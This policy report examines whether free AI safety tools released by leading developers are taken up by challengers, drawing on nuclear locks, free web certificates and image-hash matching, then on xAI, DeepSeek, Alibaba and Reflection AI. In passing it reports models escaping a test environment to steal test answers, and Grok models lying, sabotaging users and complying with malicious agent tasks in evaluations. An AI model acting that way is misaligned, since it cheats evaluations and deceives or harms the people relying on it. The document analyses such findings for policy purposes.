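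The proposal closest to the forum's work is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and look for recurring failures, so that it could recommend controls based on real incidents. Hugging Face, one of the five companies that led the drafting, had recently been affected by such an incident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to take the answers to a test.

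SAFE could give a challenger warnings that the forum shares only with its six members, without requiring the challenger to prove that it is safe. But SAFE would have to persuade companies to disclose embarrassing failures to a body that almost anyone can join. That may be possible if only a small team of analysts sees the details of each report and other members receive just the warning. SAFE is still a request for comments, and the companies with the most frontier incidents to report have not yet joined.

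## What happened when safety technology was given away in other fields

Organisations that share AI safety knowledge are too new to have much of a track record. Governments and companies in other fields have been giving away safety technology for far longer, and three cases are documented well enough to learn from: locks for nuclear weapons, encryption for websites, and software that recognises known images of child abuse or terrorism.

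### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about ways to make nuclear weapons harder to misuse. One was the permissive action link (PAL), an electro-mechanical lock that limits unauthorised launches by requiring a code. Other devices prevent accidents, such as an environmental sensing device that distinguishes a weapon's normal flight from a fall off a loading truck.

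Helping an enemy in this way made sense because, in a crisis, either side could mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that any country with the bomb should get help with PALs. But the United States has refused to help some countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to find out why.

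| Recipient | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

Ding's explanation is that simple methods can be shared just by disclosing them. An engineer who learns that a weapon can carry a coded lock already has much of the help they need, and can design the lock without showing anyone the weapon.

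A complex device also takes know-how that engineers gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. To pass it on, specialists from both countries have to discuss how the device fits into a warhead and how it might fail, while keeping their weapon designs secret. This requires trust, which in Ding's account comes from robust technical cooperation. American scientists had that kind of working relationship with the Russians but not with the Chinese or the Pakistanis.

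Other scholars emphasise the giver's motives. Helping a rival hurts the giver politically at home and among allies. It may also encourage proliferation, because it looks like approval of the recipient's weapons. A country with safer weapons might handle them more boldly, which is the risk compensation described earlier.

The Soviet case is hard to explain by political risk alone, since helping Moscow was very awkward between 1961 and 1963, the years of the Berlin Wall's construction and the Cuban missile crisis. Concern about proliferation doesn't explain the Chinese case well, because China had had nuclear weapons since 1964. Pakistan fits every explanation. It first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so American help would have looked like a reward for testing.

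Later events in China give more support to the political explanation, suggesting that working contact isn't enough when governments are unwilling. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the opening of the early 1970s, China was eager to learn and the United States was eager to resume scientific contact. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. But according to the NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts still meet there unofficially.

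Four cases are too few to settle how complexity affects the sharing of safety technology. The only simple technology dates from the 1960s and all the complex ones from the 1990s or later, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from that of the period. Russia and China also differed politically, because the US government badly wanted the former Soviet arsenal kept secure. The most cautious reading is that sharing a simple method takes only political will, and a complex one also takes working contact.

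Most AI safety tools are files, so they look simple to share. A challenger can download a classifier or watermarking code without meeting anyone who made it. Evaluation suites depend more on unwritten know-how. Reflection AI had to notice that a stray dollar sign was spoiling its scores, and testers learn from experience how to bring out a model's full ability. For evaluation, a workshop or an experienced recruit may help a challenger more than another free test.

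RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL example to AI. It agrees that contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible, but warns that technical help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects. Leading AI developers have the same problem with new competitors, because the close contact that passes on know-how also gives competitors more chances to learn how the leader builds its models.

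The comparison with nuclear weapons locks fails mainly because companies have less reason than governments to adopt safety technology. A government that locks its weapons gains control over them and gives up little, but a company that filters its chatbot turns away some paying customers. The company may therefore refuse a safety tool even when it is free.

### Free certificates for websites

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic with visitors so that nobody on the network can read or alter it. To use HTTPS, the site needs a certificate, a signed file that links its name to a cryptographic key. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 a one-year certificate for a single site cost an average of $178 from the five largest paid suppliers. Administrators often took more than an hour to install one, and had to do it again every year or so.

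Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public in December 2015. It gives a certificate to almost anyone who controls a web address, free of charge and with no membership test. The process needs no human on either side:

1. A program on the website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt sets a task that only someone in control of the address can do, such as placing a particular file on the site.
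3. The program does the task, receives the certificate and installs it.
4. It repeats the process before the certificate expires, which happens after 90 days.

The certificates are deliberately short-lived to encourage automatic renewal, since few people want to renew one by hand every three months. Automation also keeps the service cheap. In 2018 it cost about $3 million to run, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates.

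Many site owners didn't have to decide whether to use Let's Encrypt, because around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built it into their services. A plugin for cPanel, a program for managing web servers, accounts for nearly half of the site names that have Let's Encrypt certificates.

#### How much of the web became encrypted

The size of the change depends on the browser and the starting date. In Firefox, the worldwide share of encrypted connections rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then levelled off, according to *10 years* (2025), a history by ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. In Chrome, the share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 72–95% in 2019, depending on the type of device. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts the starting point at 39% of page loads and adds, "We can't claim all the credit".

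Websites also had several other reasons to adopt encryption. In 2013–2014, before Let's Encrypt opened, Google announced that its search ranking would favour encrypted sites, and then that Chrome would eventually mark all others as not secure, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. The ranking advantage was slight. The warnings began in early 2017, when Chrome and Firefox started showing "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group that helped create Let's Encrypt, Chrome extended them that October to unencrypted pages with any input field. Browsers also reserved some new features, such as push notifications, for encrypted sites.

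Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 popular, long-lived sites through this period, so we can compare the pace of change before and after the warnings.

| Interval | Unencrypted sites at start | Unencrypted sites at end | Net fall | Sites using Let's Encrypt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 to January 2016 | 62,142 | 56,280 | 9% | 330 |
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 | 48,511 | 14% | 8,199 |
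| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 38% | 18,326 |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 20,362 | 32% | 30,229 |

Sites were already switching to HTTPS before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect. The pace didn't surge in the service's first full year, but it did in the year of the browser warnings. Let's Encrypt also grew fastest after the warnings, so the free certificates and the warnings probably reinforced each other. However, these are popular sites, and the free service mattered more to small ones.

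Let's Encrypt's direct effect looks even smaller when measured by traffic. In 2019 its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections by users of Firefox's test version, because people spend most of their time on big sites that buy certificates elsewhere. Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web* (2016) shows that more than half of the pages loaded in desktop Chrome were encrypted by November 2016, before the warnings began. The large sites had adopted encryption mostly without the influence of Let's Encrypt or the warnings.

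Let's Encrypt's contribution looks much larger when measured by sites instead of visits. By January 2019, it covered 58% of all active site names with certificates, and most of the sites that adopted it had not used encryption before. It therefore helped small operators most, and they resemble the companies that AI leaders hope to reach.

The free service also made the warnings easier to justify. A browser that labelled every hobby site "Not secure" when the remedy cost $178 a year would have angered a lot of people. Google evidently saw the connection, since its *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (2017) describes Chrome as a leading sponsor of Let's Encrypt. This is an example of the enforcement effect in the decision rule, in which lowering the cost of compliance lets somebody else raise the penalty for refusing.

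Free ways of proving a website's identity had failed before Let's Encrypt. The company StartCom offered free certificates for non-commercial sites from 2011, but it charged to cancel them and lacked Let's Encrypt's full automation. DANE, another free method, dates from 2012 and was barely adopted, because browsers and websites each had no reason to support it until the other did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing ordinary certificates that existing browsers already accepted. Watermarks are more like DANE, since they are of little use until readers have detectors.

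Some sites still don't encrypt their pages. By 2020, encrypted pages made up 95% to 99% of Chrome navigations, and the figure then stopped rising, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. In response, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for Chrome to ask users' permission before they first open any unencrypted public site, beginning in October 2026.

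AI companies differ from websites in two ways. First, a safety classifier can be expensive to run and refuses some requests, whereas encryption barely slows a modern site and takes nothing away from its visitors. Second, a browser checks a site's certificate on every visit, so the site can't pretend to have one, but no third party checks whether an AI company has switched on its chatbot's filter.

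### Matching known images

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. It uses perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that still match after an image is resized or slightly altered, whereas cryptographic hashes match only identical files.

Microsoft gave the technology to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children, and licenses it free to organisations it approves. Facebook began using it in 2011. American law requires companies to report abuse images they find but doesn't require them to look for any, so the early adopters acted partly by choice. They also had strong reasons, since hardly any advertiser or user will tolerate such images.

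#### A shared database with an entry test

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, uses the same method for terrorist material. A member that finds a beheading video, for instance, adds its hash to a shared database, and other members can check their own uploads against it without receiving the video. At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 different items (GIFCT, 2025). Each member applies its own rules, so a match doesn't automatically lead to removal.

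Only members can use the database, and to join, a company must:

- ban terrorist and violent extremist activity in its public rules
- handle users' reports and appeals
- be willing to explore new technical methods
- publish regular transparency reports
- commit itself publicly to respecting human rights
- support civil society groups that oppose extremism

These conditions concern conduct, whereas the Frontier Model Forum also requires a company to be able to build or widely deploy frontier models. Cost is also less of an obstacle. Euronews (2021) reported suggested contributions of $0 to $1 million a year, depending on revenue, but members must now pay annual dues that vary by tier.

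GIFCT staff also help applicants to pass by advising them on writing policies and transparency reports. In 2024 this work led some applicants to publish their first transparency report, others to tighten their rules on extremism, and others to make a human rights commitment, with two to four companies taking each step. The numbers are small, but they are direct evidence that conditional access to a safety tool can change a company's conduct. The arrangement resembles the conditional bargain from the earlier models, except that the newcomer doesn't have to stop competing.

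GIFCT's membership grew from four companies to 33 by the end of 2024 and nearly 40 a year later. Its *2025* (2025), a review of the year, lists Anthropic, TikTok, Snap and Roblox among the seven companies that joined. The database doesn't explain all of this growth, because governments also pressed the industry hard after an attacker in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast a massacre live in 2019.

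The companies that most need the tool may be the least likely to apply. In the 2024 report, the chair of GIFCT's advisory committee wrote of the need to reach platforms "at higher risk and with less interest in regulation". Membership doesn't guarantee good practice in all of a company's services. MEGA, a file-storage company, is a member and uses or is connecting to the database. But Ofcom's *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* records that the British regulator doubted whether another MEGA service had adequate matching for child abuse images.

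A shared list can also spread mistakes. In a letter published by APC, a network of digital-rights organisations, civil society groups warned the founding companies that automated removal destroys evidence of war crimes and silences legitimate speech. Members can tell GIFCT when they disagree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of the hashes on the list had any feedback. AI developers who shared a list of forbidden prompts would need a better way to find its errors.

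#### Small platforms

The most telling evidence on small companies comes from Britain, where duties to keep illegal material off online services took effect in March 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, recommends perceptual hash matching for every file-sharing service at high risk of hosting child abuse images, whatever its size. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) follows what happened when it approached such services. Its updates up to April 2026 name ten:

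| Response | Services |
|---|---|
| Added perceptual hash matching | 1Fichier, Gofile, Pixeldrain |
| Blocked British users | Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare, Nippyspace |
| Became unavailable, apparently worldwide | Nippybox, Yolobit |
| Still under investigation | Im.ge |

Free matching technology had existed for well over a decade, but these three services added matching only after a regulator contacted them. The price of the software can't have been the main obstacle, although a service with a bad reputation might have struggled to get Microsoft's approval. Lack of knowledge may have been another obstacle. Ofcom's *Wojtek's compliance assurances* describes how Ofcom staff went through the available options with Gofile's provider, which then chose one.

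Four services chose to leave the British market. An AI challenger could do the same by withholding a model from Europe or California. Pressure on some services also moved the problem to another, since two services under investigation were redirecting users to Pixeldrain before it had matching. Ofcom deliberately chose high-risk services, so ordinary small platforms may well be more willing to comply.

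Some small platforms do use free matching when it is easy to use. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offers smaller platforms a free service called Image Intercept that checks uploads against the IWF's list. By the end of 2025, the service had processed more than 12.5 million images and videos and found over 16,000 matches, about one in 780, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*.

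Image matching is an easier problem than most of AI safety. Abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so a platform loses no legitimate customers by blocking them, and every platform can use the same list. An AI classifier has to judge new sentences under a policy that reasonable people dispute. The closest equivalent to an image list is a list of known jailbreaks, but an attacker can reword a prompt far more thoroughly than anyone can alter a photograph while keeping it recognisable.

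### Which AI tools have the same advantages

Encryption and image matching cost very little to run and work automatically once a company has installed them. Adoption also rose when browser makers pressed companies to use encryption, and when governments and a regulator pressed them to use image matching. A nuclear lock is also cheap to keep in place, but the pressure to use it came mostly from each government's own fear of losing control. The table compares the AI tools on these three features.

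| AI tool | Running cost | Automatic once installed? | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | About 0.6% more time per token in Google's test | Yes, though someone must run the detector | EU law since August 2026 |
| Safety classifier | From about 1% to 25% more computing in published figures | Mostly, though staff must adjust it and review cases | Strong for the largest developers, weak for others |
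| Evaluation suite | $29 to $213 for a run of one cybersecurity suite, plus skilled staff | No | Strong for the largest developers; outsiders can also test released models |
| Interpretability tool | Often new tools for every model | No | Almost none |

Only text watermarking has all three, and its adoption followed the same course as encryption's. The free code was available for almost two years before the legal deadline led other leading developers to adopt watermarking.

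Classifiers could come closer if they keep getting cheaper to run and somebody installs them by default, as hosting companies did for websites. The nearest equivalents in AI are the cloud companies that run open-weights models for customers, which could switch on a filter such as Llama Guard for every new account. That would protect many deployers' products, but a new competitor that hosts its own model would still choose its own settings.

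Evaluation suites will probably never be automatic in this way, since someone has to interpret the results and be willing to delay a release. Their adoption therefore depends more on outside pressure, which is weakest for new competitors below the legal thresholds. The British file-sharing cases suggest that a free tool can go unused for years when outside pressure is weak, but that some companies will adopt it within months once an official asks about it and helps them choose.

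## Whether challengers have taken up the tools

Ofcom could see the file-sharing services change, because each one either added image matching or didn't. Evidence about AI developers is seldom so clear. It takes four main forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Downloads:** how many times people have fetched a tool.
- **Mentions:** a developer names the tool in its safety framework or a model card.
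- **Use:** a developer runs the tool on a model it releases and publishes the result.
- **Changed conduct:** a developer does something because of the tool that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release.

Download counts are weak evidence of uptake by challengers because they combine deployers, researchers and challengers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, compared 13 versions of open safety classifiers. Alibaba's Qwen Team ran Meta's Llama Guard to show that its own classifier scored higher. Downloads for either purpose would add to Meta's count without screening any customer's messages. Software that automatically downloads a new copy each time it runs also inflates the count. Counts can also understate use, because a challenger can download a classifier once, copy it to thousands of machines and screen millions of conversations.

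A mention connects a tool to a developer, but a framework can name a test that the company says only that it "may" use. The table therefore focuses on use and changed conduct. It covers the four challengers with the most informative documents.

| Developer | Shared tools used | Results published? | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | VCT, WMDP, MASK and other public tests; an audit tool built on Petri | Yes, since August 2025 | xAI credits test results for its biology and chemistry filters; no delay reported |
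| DeepSeek | Six public tests of harmful answers and bias | For R1, but the V4 report has no safety section | None reported |
| Alibaba | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope; public test sets for its own classifier | Yes, for those projects | Changed training to fix a language fault |
| Reflection AI | Inspect, VCT, WMDP, BioTIER | Yes | Rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" and released it |

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now also trades as SpaceXAI. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that gave 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example of a limit. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The draft left the real limits to a later version. In July the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on August 20, along with the finished framework.

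xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relied heavily on free tests. It named VCT and WMDP, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. For conduct it named MASK and a test of flattery that Anthropic had introduced. But it set only two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a private test that xAI developed with SecureBio.
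- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK.

Neither limit is strict. A model could answer 49 of 1,000 restricted questions and still pass, and Grok 4 passed despite lying in 43% of cases on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The objection is mostly right, although a model that lies less is also easier to oversee.

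xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, gives results on about a dozen public tests. One came from OpenAI and measures whether a model can manipulate another model into saying a codeword. xAI also built an audit tool on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic had released earlier that year. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 sabotaged users in 14% of the scenarios meant to tempt it, compared with 23% for Grok 4.

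The same card has the best evidence of changed conduct. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the virology test, against a human baseline of 22%, and 91% on WMDP's biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%. xAI wrote that it had added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge "in response to these results". Its August 2025 framework already described filters of this kind, so they can't have been new in April. Earlier scores may have prompted them, since Grok 4 did about as well on both tests. In either case, xAI says that scores on free tests led it to add a safeguard that it runs on its products.

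A bad result on another public test had less effect. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of the requests when it reasoned first and 4% when it didn't. Grok 4.20 complied with 30%. xAI released it anyway and wrote that it would explore further safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

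Publishing scores also didn't guarantee a safe product. In January 2026, the *AI Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The non-profit tested Grok's app, website and X account, and criticised the content moderation and age checks.

xAI has since made its framework harder to check. A version from June 2026, by xAI (2026), names none of the public tests and gives no numerical limits. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed in August and still reports results on VCT (67.4%) and WMDP. It states that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but outsiders can't verify this without knowing the thresholds.

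In the new card, xAI also grades MASK differently. It no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 lied in 1.9% of cases by this measure, while Grok 4.20 lied in 27% on the version xAI used in April. The change is defensible because playing a role isn't lying, but it means the new figure can't be compared with the old one or with other companies' MASK scores. The card also leaves out AgentHarm and the audit based on Petri.

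### DeepSeek

DeepSeek ran R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, through six public tests, including a set of attacks that Anthropic had collected. For four of the tests, it used an independent platform's published scores, which it recorded in April. By then, R1 had been public for about three months, so those scores can't have influenced the release.

The company built its own filter for R1's official service. The filter first compares each request with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, which judges it against a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works similarly, but DeepSeek had its version first.

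On HarmBench, a public test made up of requests that a model should refuse, R1 responded safely 89.3% of the time with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak performance partly to requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which are much less dangerous than weapons questions. It recommends that developers who run R1 in their own services add a similar filter.

DeepSeek seems to have published less about safety since then. The AI policy newsletter Transformer found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2's safety before releasing it in December 2025 (*The problem with DeepSeek*). DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but its table of contents lists none on safety. DeepSeek may have tested V4 and kept the results private. DeepSeek's report estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by about three to six months,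 which makes DeepSeek one of the challengers whose conduct matters most to the norm.

### Alibaba

Alibaba responded to the leaders' free classifiers by releasing its own. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, released free under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba had two main complaints about existing tools. They labelled everything either safe or unsafe, so Alibaba added a "controversial" label that each user can treat as they like. They also judged only finished answers, so Alibaba built a version that checks each word as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

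The smallest Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 82.0 across seven sets of English answers, while Llama Guard 4, which is 20 times larger, scored 67.5. A perfect F1 score is 100, and both missed harm and false alarms lower it. The comparison somewhat favours Alibaba, which counted the better of its classifier's strict and loose settings on each test. But a filter this small should be much cheaper to run, so Alibaba, a challenger, may have cut other companies' running costs by more than Meta did.

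Alibaba still bore the fixed cost of building its own classifier, Qwen3Guard, even though the leaders offered theirs for free. It trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as *TRACE* lists for the first Llama Guard, and used its own larger models to label much of the data. Using public test sets, including one from OpenAI, saved it some work on testing.

Meta's classifier might not have suited Alibaba in any case. Alibaba's safety policy covers "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as deliberately false information about matters such as government actions and historical events. Chinese also makes up 27% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than any other language.

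The report shows that Qwen3Guard can help train a safer model and interrupt harmful answers, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba uses it on its public chatbot. The clearest case of Alibaba using a leader's tool is still its use of Gemma Scope in its work on language mixing.

Other developers have also used open models more than finished safety tools. NVIDIA built its safety classifier on Meta's Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, and trained it on about 515,000 examples. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built its WildGuard classifier on a Mistral model. A challenger that releases its model weights can therefore help others with safety without intending to.

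Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has written a framework for frontier AI risks that resembles Western ones. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark what is unacceptable. The European code covers similar risks, so Chinese and Western researchers evidently agree on much of what to test for. But the laboratory's framework doesn't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to run these tests.

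### Other open-weights developers

Reflection AI went further in testing Beam than the other three challengers did in testing their models. The free tests probably changed what the company measured, since a start-up could hardly have written its own virology exam, but they had no noticeable effect on what it released.

Federal oversight is unlikely to explain Reflection's testing. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that even the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weights models. State or European rules may still apply to Beam, and a new company also has to persuade business customers that its model is safe.

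Most of the other open-weights models in Reflection's comparison refused far fewer high-risk biology requests than Beam did. Their developers may run filters on their own services, which the test would not measure, but the result suggests that few developers put much effort into training the models themselves to refuse.

The number of developers with published safety policies roughly indicates how widely the norm has spread. METR found twelve in 2025, half of which were outside the Frontier Model Forum: xAI, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA. Neither Mistral AI nor any Chinese developer was on the list. A company without a published policy may still run shared tests. Mistral has signed the EU code for general-purpose models, but this does not indicate which tools it uses.

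A better measure would be the share of open-weights releases that report safety tests, compared before and after free tools became common. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the tools, since the new laws arrived in the same period.

### A survey of AI Alliance members

The AI Alliance, a group of more than 140 companies, universities and other organisations that favour open AI development, surveyed its members about safety in 2024 and received 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report that respondents rated safety's importance at about 8 out of 10. Respondents gave the law, regulation and customer satisfaction as their reasons, in that order, and some also cited competitive pressure. The EU AI Act was the main regulation they had in mind, wherever they were based.

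Respondents most wanted better safety tests, because they didn't trust the existing ones. Their next priorities were automated red-teaming and better filters. Many free tests existed by then, so price was probably not the main obstacle. Two thirds of respondents had never seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, and they may see little reason to accept a delay.

The survey mostly describes deployers. About half the respondents worked for large companies, which made up only 19% of the alliance's members. The models respondents used most were OpenAI's GPT models and Llama. The respondents also belonged to the alliance, and Meta and IBM, which both give away classifiers, led its safety group. The results therefore can't show how common free safety tools are among challengers, or even among all deployers.

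Spisak and colleagues do mention one widely used free tool, lm-evaluation-harness. Dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA, Cohere and Nous Research, use it internally to test language models. Most of its many tests have nothing to do with safety, so developers have a commercial reason to install it. Adding a safety test to software that engineers already use may be a better way to reach challengers than releasing another tool.

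### Law, rivals and national policy

xAI's documents changed as the law did. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the month xAI finished its framework, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code. That framework defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published two days before California's law took effect, adopted the state's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The June 2026 version takes its four main risk areas from the EU code.

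But the law doesn't explain why xAI chose these particular tests. Neither California nor the EU code requires VCT or MASK, and xAI's draft named VCT six months before the European duties began. As with watermarking, the law probably pushed the company to publish something, and the free tools influenced what it published.

Pressure from rivals is a plausible reason xAI used Petri, since Anthropic had already published unflattering Petri results for Grok 4. The leaders had both lowered the cost of testing and made it riskier for xAI not to test.

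National policy better explains the filters that Chinese companies build. China regulates what public chatbots may say, so DeepSeek and Alibaba need filters whether or not Western companies give theirs away. DeepSeek's policy requires its filter to check that answers follow local laws and policies. The regulation applies mainly to what chatbots say in public, which may be why DeepSeek reports more on harmful answers than on dangerous capabilities.

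Researchers who have used a test at one company may also bring it to their next employer. But companies rarely explain who chose their tests or why, so this is hard to check.

### Cheap parts and costly parts

Challengers may be adopting only the cheap parts of the safety norm. A developer can run a public test for a few hundred dollars and report the score in a model card. Delaying a model or letting an outside auditor publish unfavorable findings costs far more, and free tools do little to reduce that cost.

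xAI's conduct mostly fits this description. It publishes many scores, but it released Grok 4.20 despite the AgentHarm result, and its framework no longer contains a public limit that a model could fail. It did give outside evaluators early access to Grok 4.20 and an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.6 card states that the evaluators confirmed its results on hacking, but doesn't name them. DeepSeek's filter also keeps costs down, since the expensive check runs only when a keyword matches. Reflection fits the description less well, because it paid for experts and a trial that no free tool provided.

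A lack of known delays is weak evidence by itself. Companies seldom announce release dates far in advance, so one could hold back a model for a month without outsiders noticing. A company also has no need to delay a model that passes its tests. The clearest proof would be a challenger that published a strict limit, had a model fail it, and delayed the release. Outsiders can't see this happen if the limits are secret, and it won't happen if they are so loose that every model passes.

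The decision rule predicts much the same pattern even if challengers are sincere, because sharing mainly lowers the fixed cost. Cheap adoption is therefore worth much only if it leads to costlier steps later. The latest documents at xAI and DeepSeek suggest that it does not.

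## What leaders gain from sharing

Free safety tools have changed challengers' conduct only modestly so far, but leaders keep releasing them, so leaders probably gain something besides safer rivals. A leader may want fewer accidents anywhere in the industry, or it may sell or promote something that free safety tools make more attractive. It may also want its own methods to become the standard, or a good reputation with regulators, customers and recruits.

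### Why a company might give a tool away

An accident at one AI company can be expensive for all the others. After a series of incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, writing that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules". Such standards would bind careful developers too. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost a leading company $2 billion in lost sales and new restrictions, and a free tool reduces the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. The tool is then worth $2 million to that company, even if rivals get most of the benefit. The largest companies have the most to lose, so they have the strongest reason to pay for a public good.

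When Meta released Llama Guard, a free safety filter, in December 2023, it had its Llama models to promote, which people had already downloaded more than 100 million times. A business that buys access to a closed model gets the seller's filters with it, but one that downloads Llama has to find its own. A free filter removes that drawback. Meta wrote that working together on safety would "build trust in the developers driving this new wave of innovation". Its partners included Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which all earn more when more companies run their own models.

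Free filters also help companies argue against restrictions on open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI backed a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3. Opposing such restrictions can serve the public as well as the companies. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) argues that open models promote competition by lowering costs and giving users local control.

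Leaders have been open about wanting to set standards. Meta's announcement listed "standardizing the development and usage of trust and safety tools" among its aims. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped that policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 safety framework, would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. A common standard can save everyone work, as it did with website certificates. It can also raise rivals' costs, which helps a company if the expense hurts them more than it hurts the company.

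Sharing free tools can raise a challenger's costs if it helps make a safety practice compulsory. In the decision rule's example, sharing reduced the cost of compliance to $29 million, but a challenger that would gain only $20 million from complying still refuses. If the free tools help persuade a legislature that the practice is affordable enough to require, the challenger must spend $29 million to gain $20 million, which leaves it $9 million worse off than when it ignored the norm. The leader was already complying and pays nothing extra. Supporters of the norm want this outcome if the practice prevents serious harm, but the requirement is a barrier to entry if the practice mainly suits the leader's own systems.

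A good reputation is valuable enough to justify most releases by itself. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A release that cost $1.5 million could pay for itself by improving the company's reputation enough to raise that value by one millionth, an increase too small to measure.

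Published safety work also helps a company respond to public criticism. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its capability tests and scaling policy. Sharing safety tools may help with recruitment too, since researchers who worry about AI risk may prefer to work for the company whose tools they already use.

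One release can serve all of these purposes, and it can benefit the public even if it also improves the company's reputation. The company's motive matters mainly because it affects what the company does later, such as whether it fixes the tool's faults once the publicity is over.

### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can check five things that each explanation predicts differently.

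| What to check | Fewer accidents | Promoting a product | Setting the standard | A good name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool match what the company uses? | Yes, closely | Only if the product needs it | Yes, since its own method is the standard | It needn't |
| Does the company maintain it? | As long as the risk lasts | As long as it promotes the product | At least until others depend on it | Less once the publicity fades |
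| How free is the licence? | Open to every developer | Perhaps tied to the product | Free to use, but the company controls changes | Free enough for a good headline |
| Does the company measure uptake? | Among rivals, along with harm prevented | Among the product's users | Among rivals and regulators | By downloads |
| Does it support rules that bind itself? | Yes, even costly ones | Yes, unless they restrict the product | Yes, if they match its existing practice | In public, perhaps less so in private |

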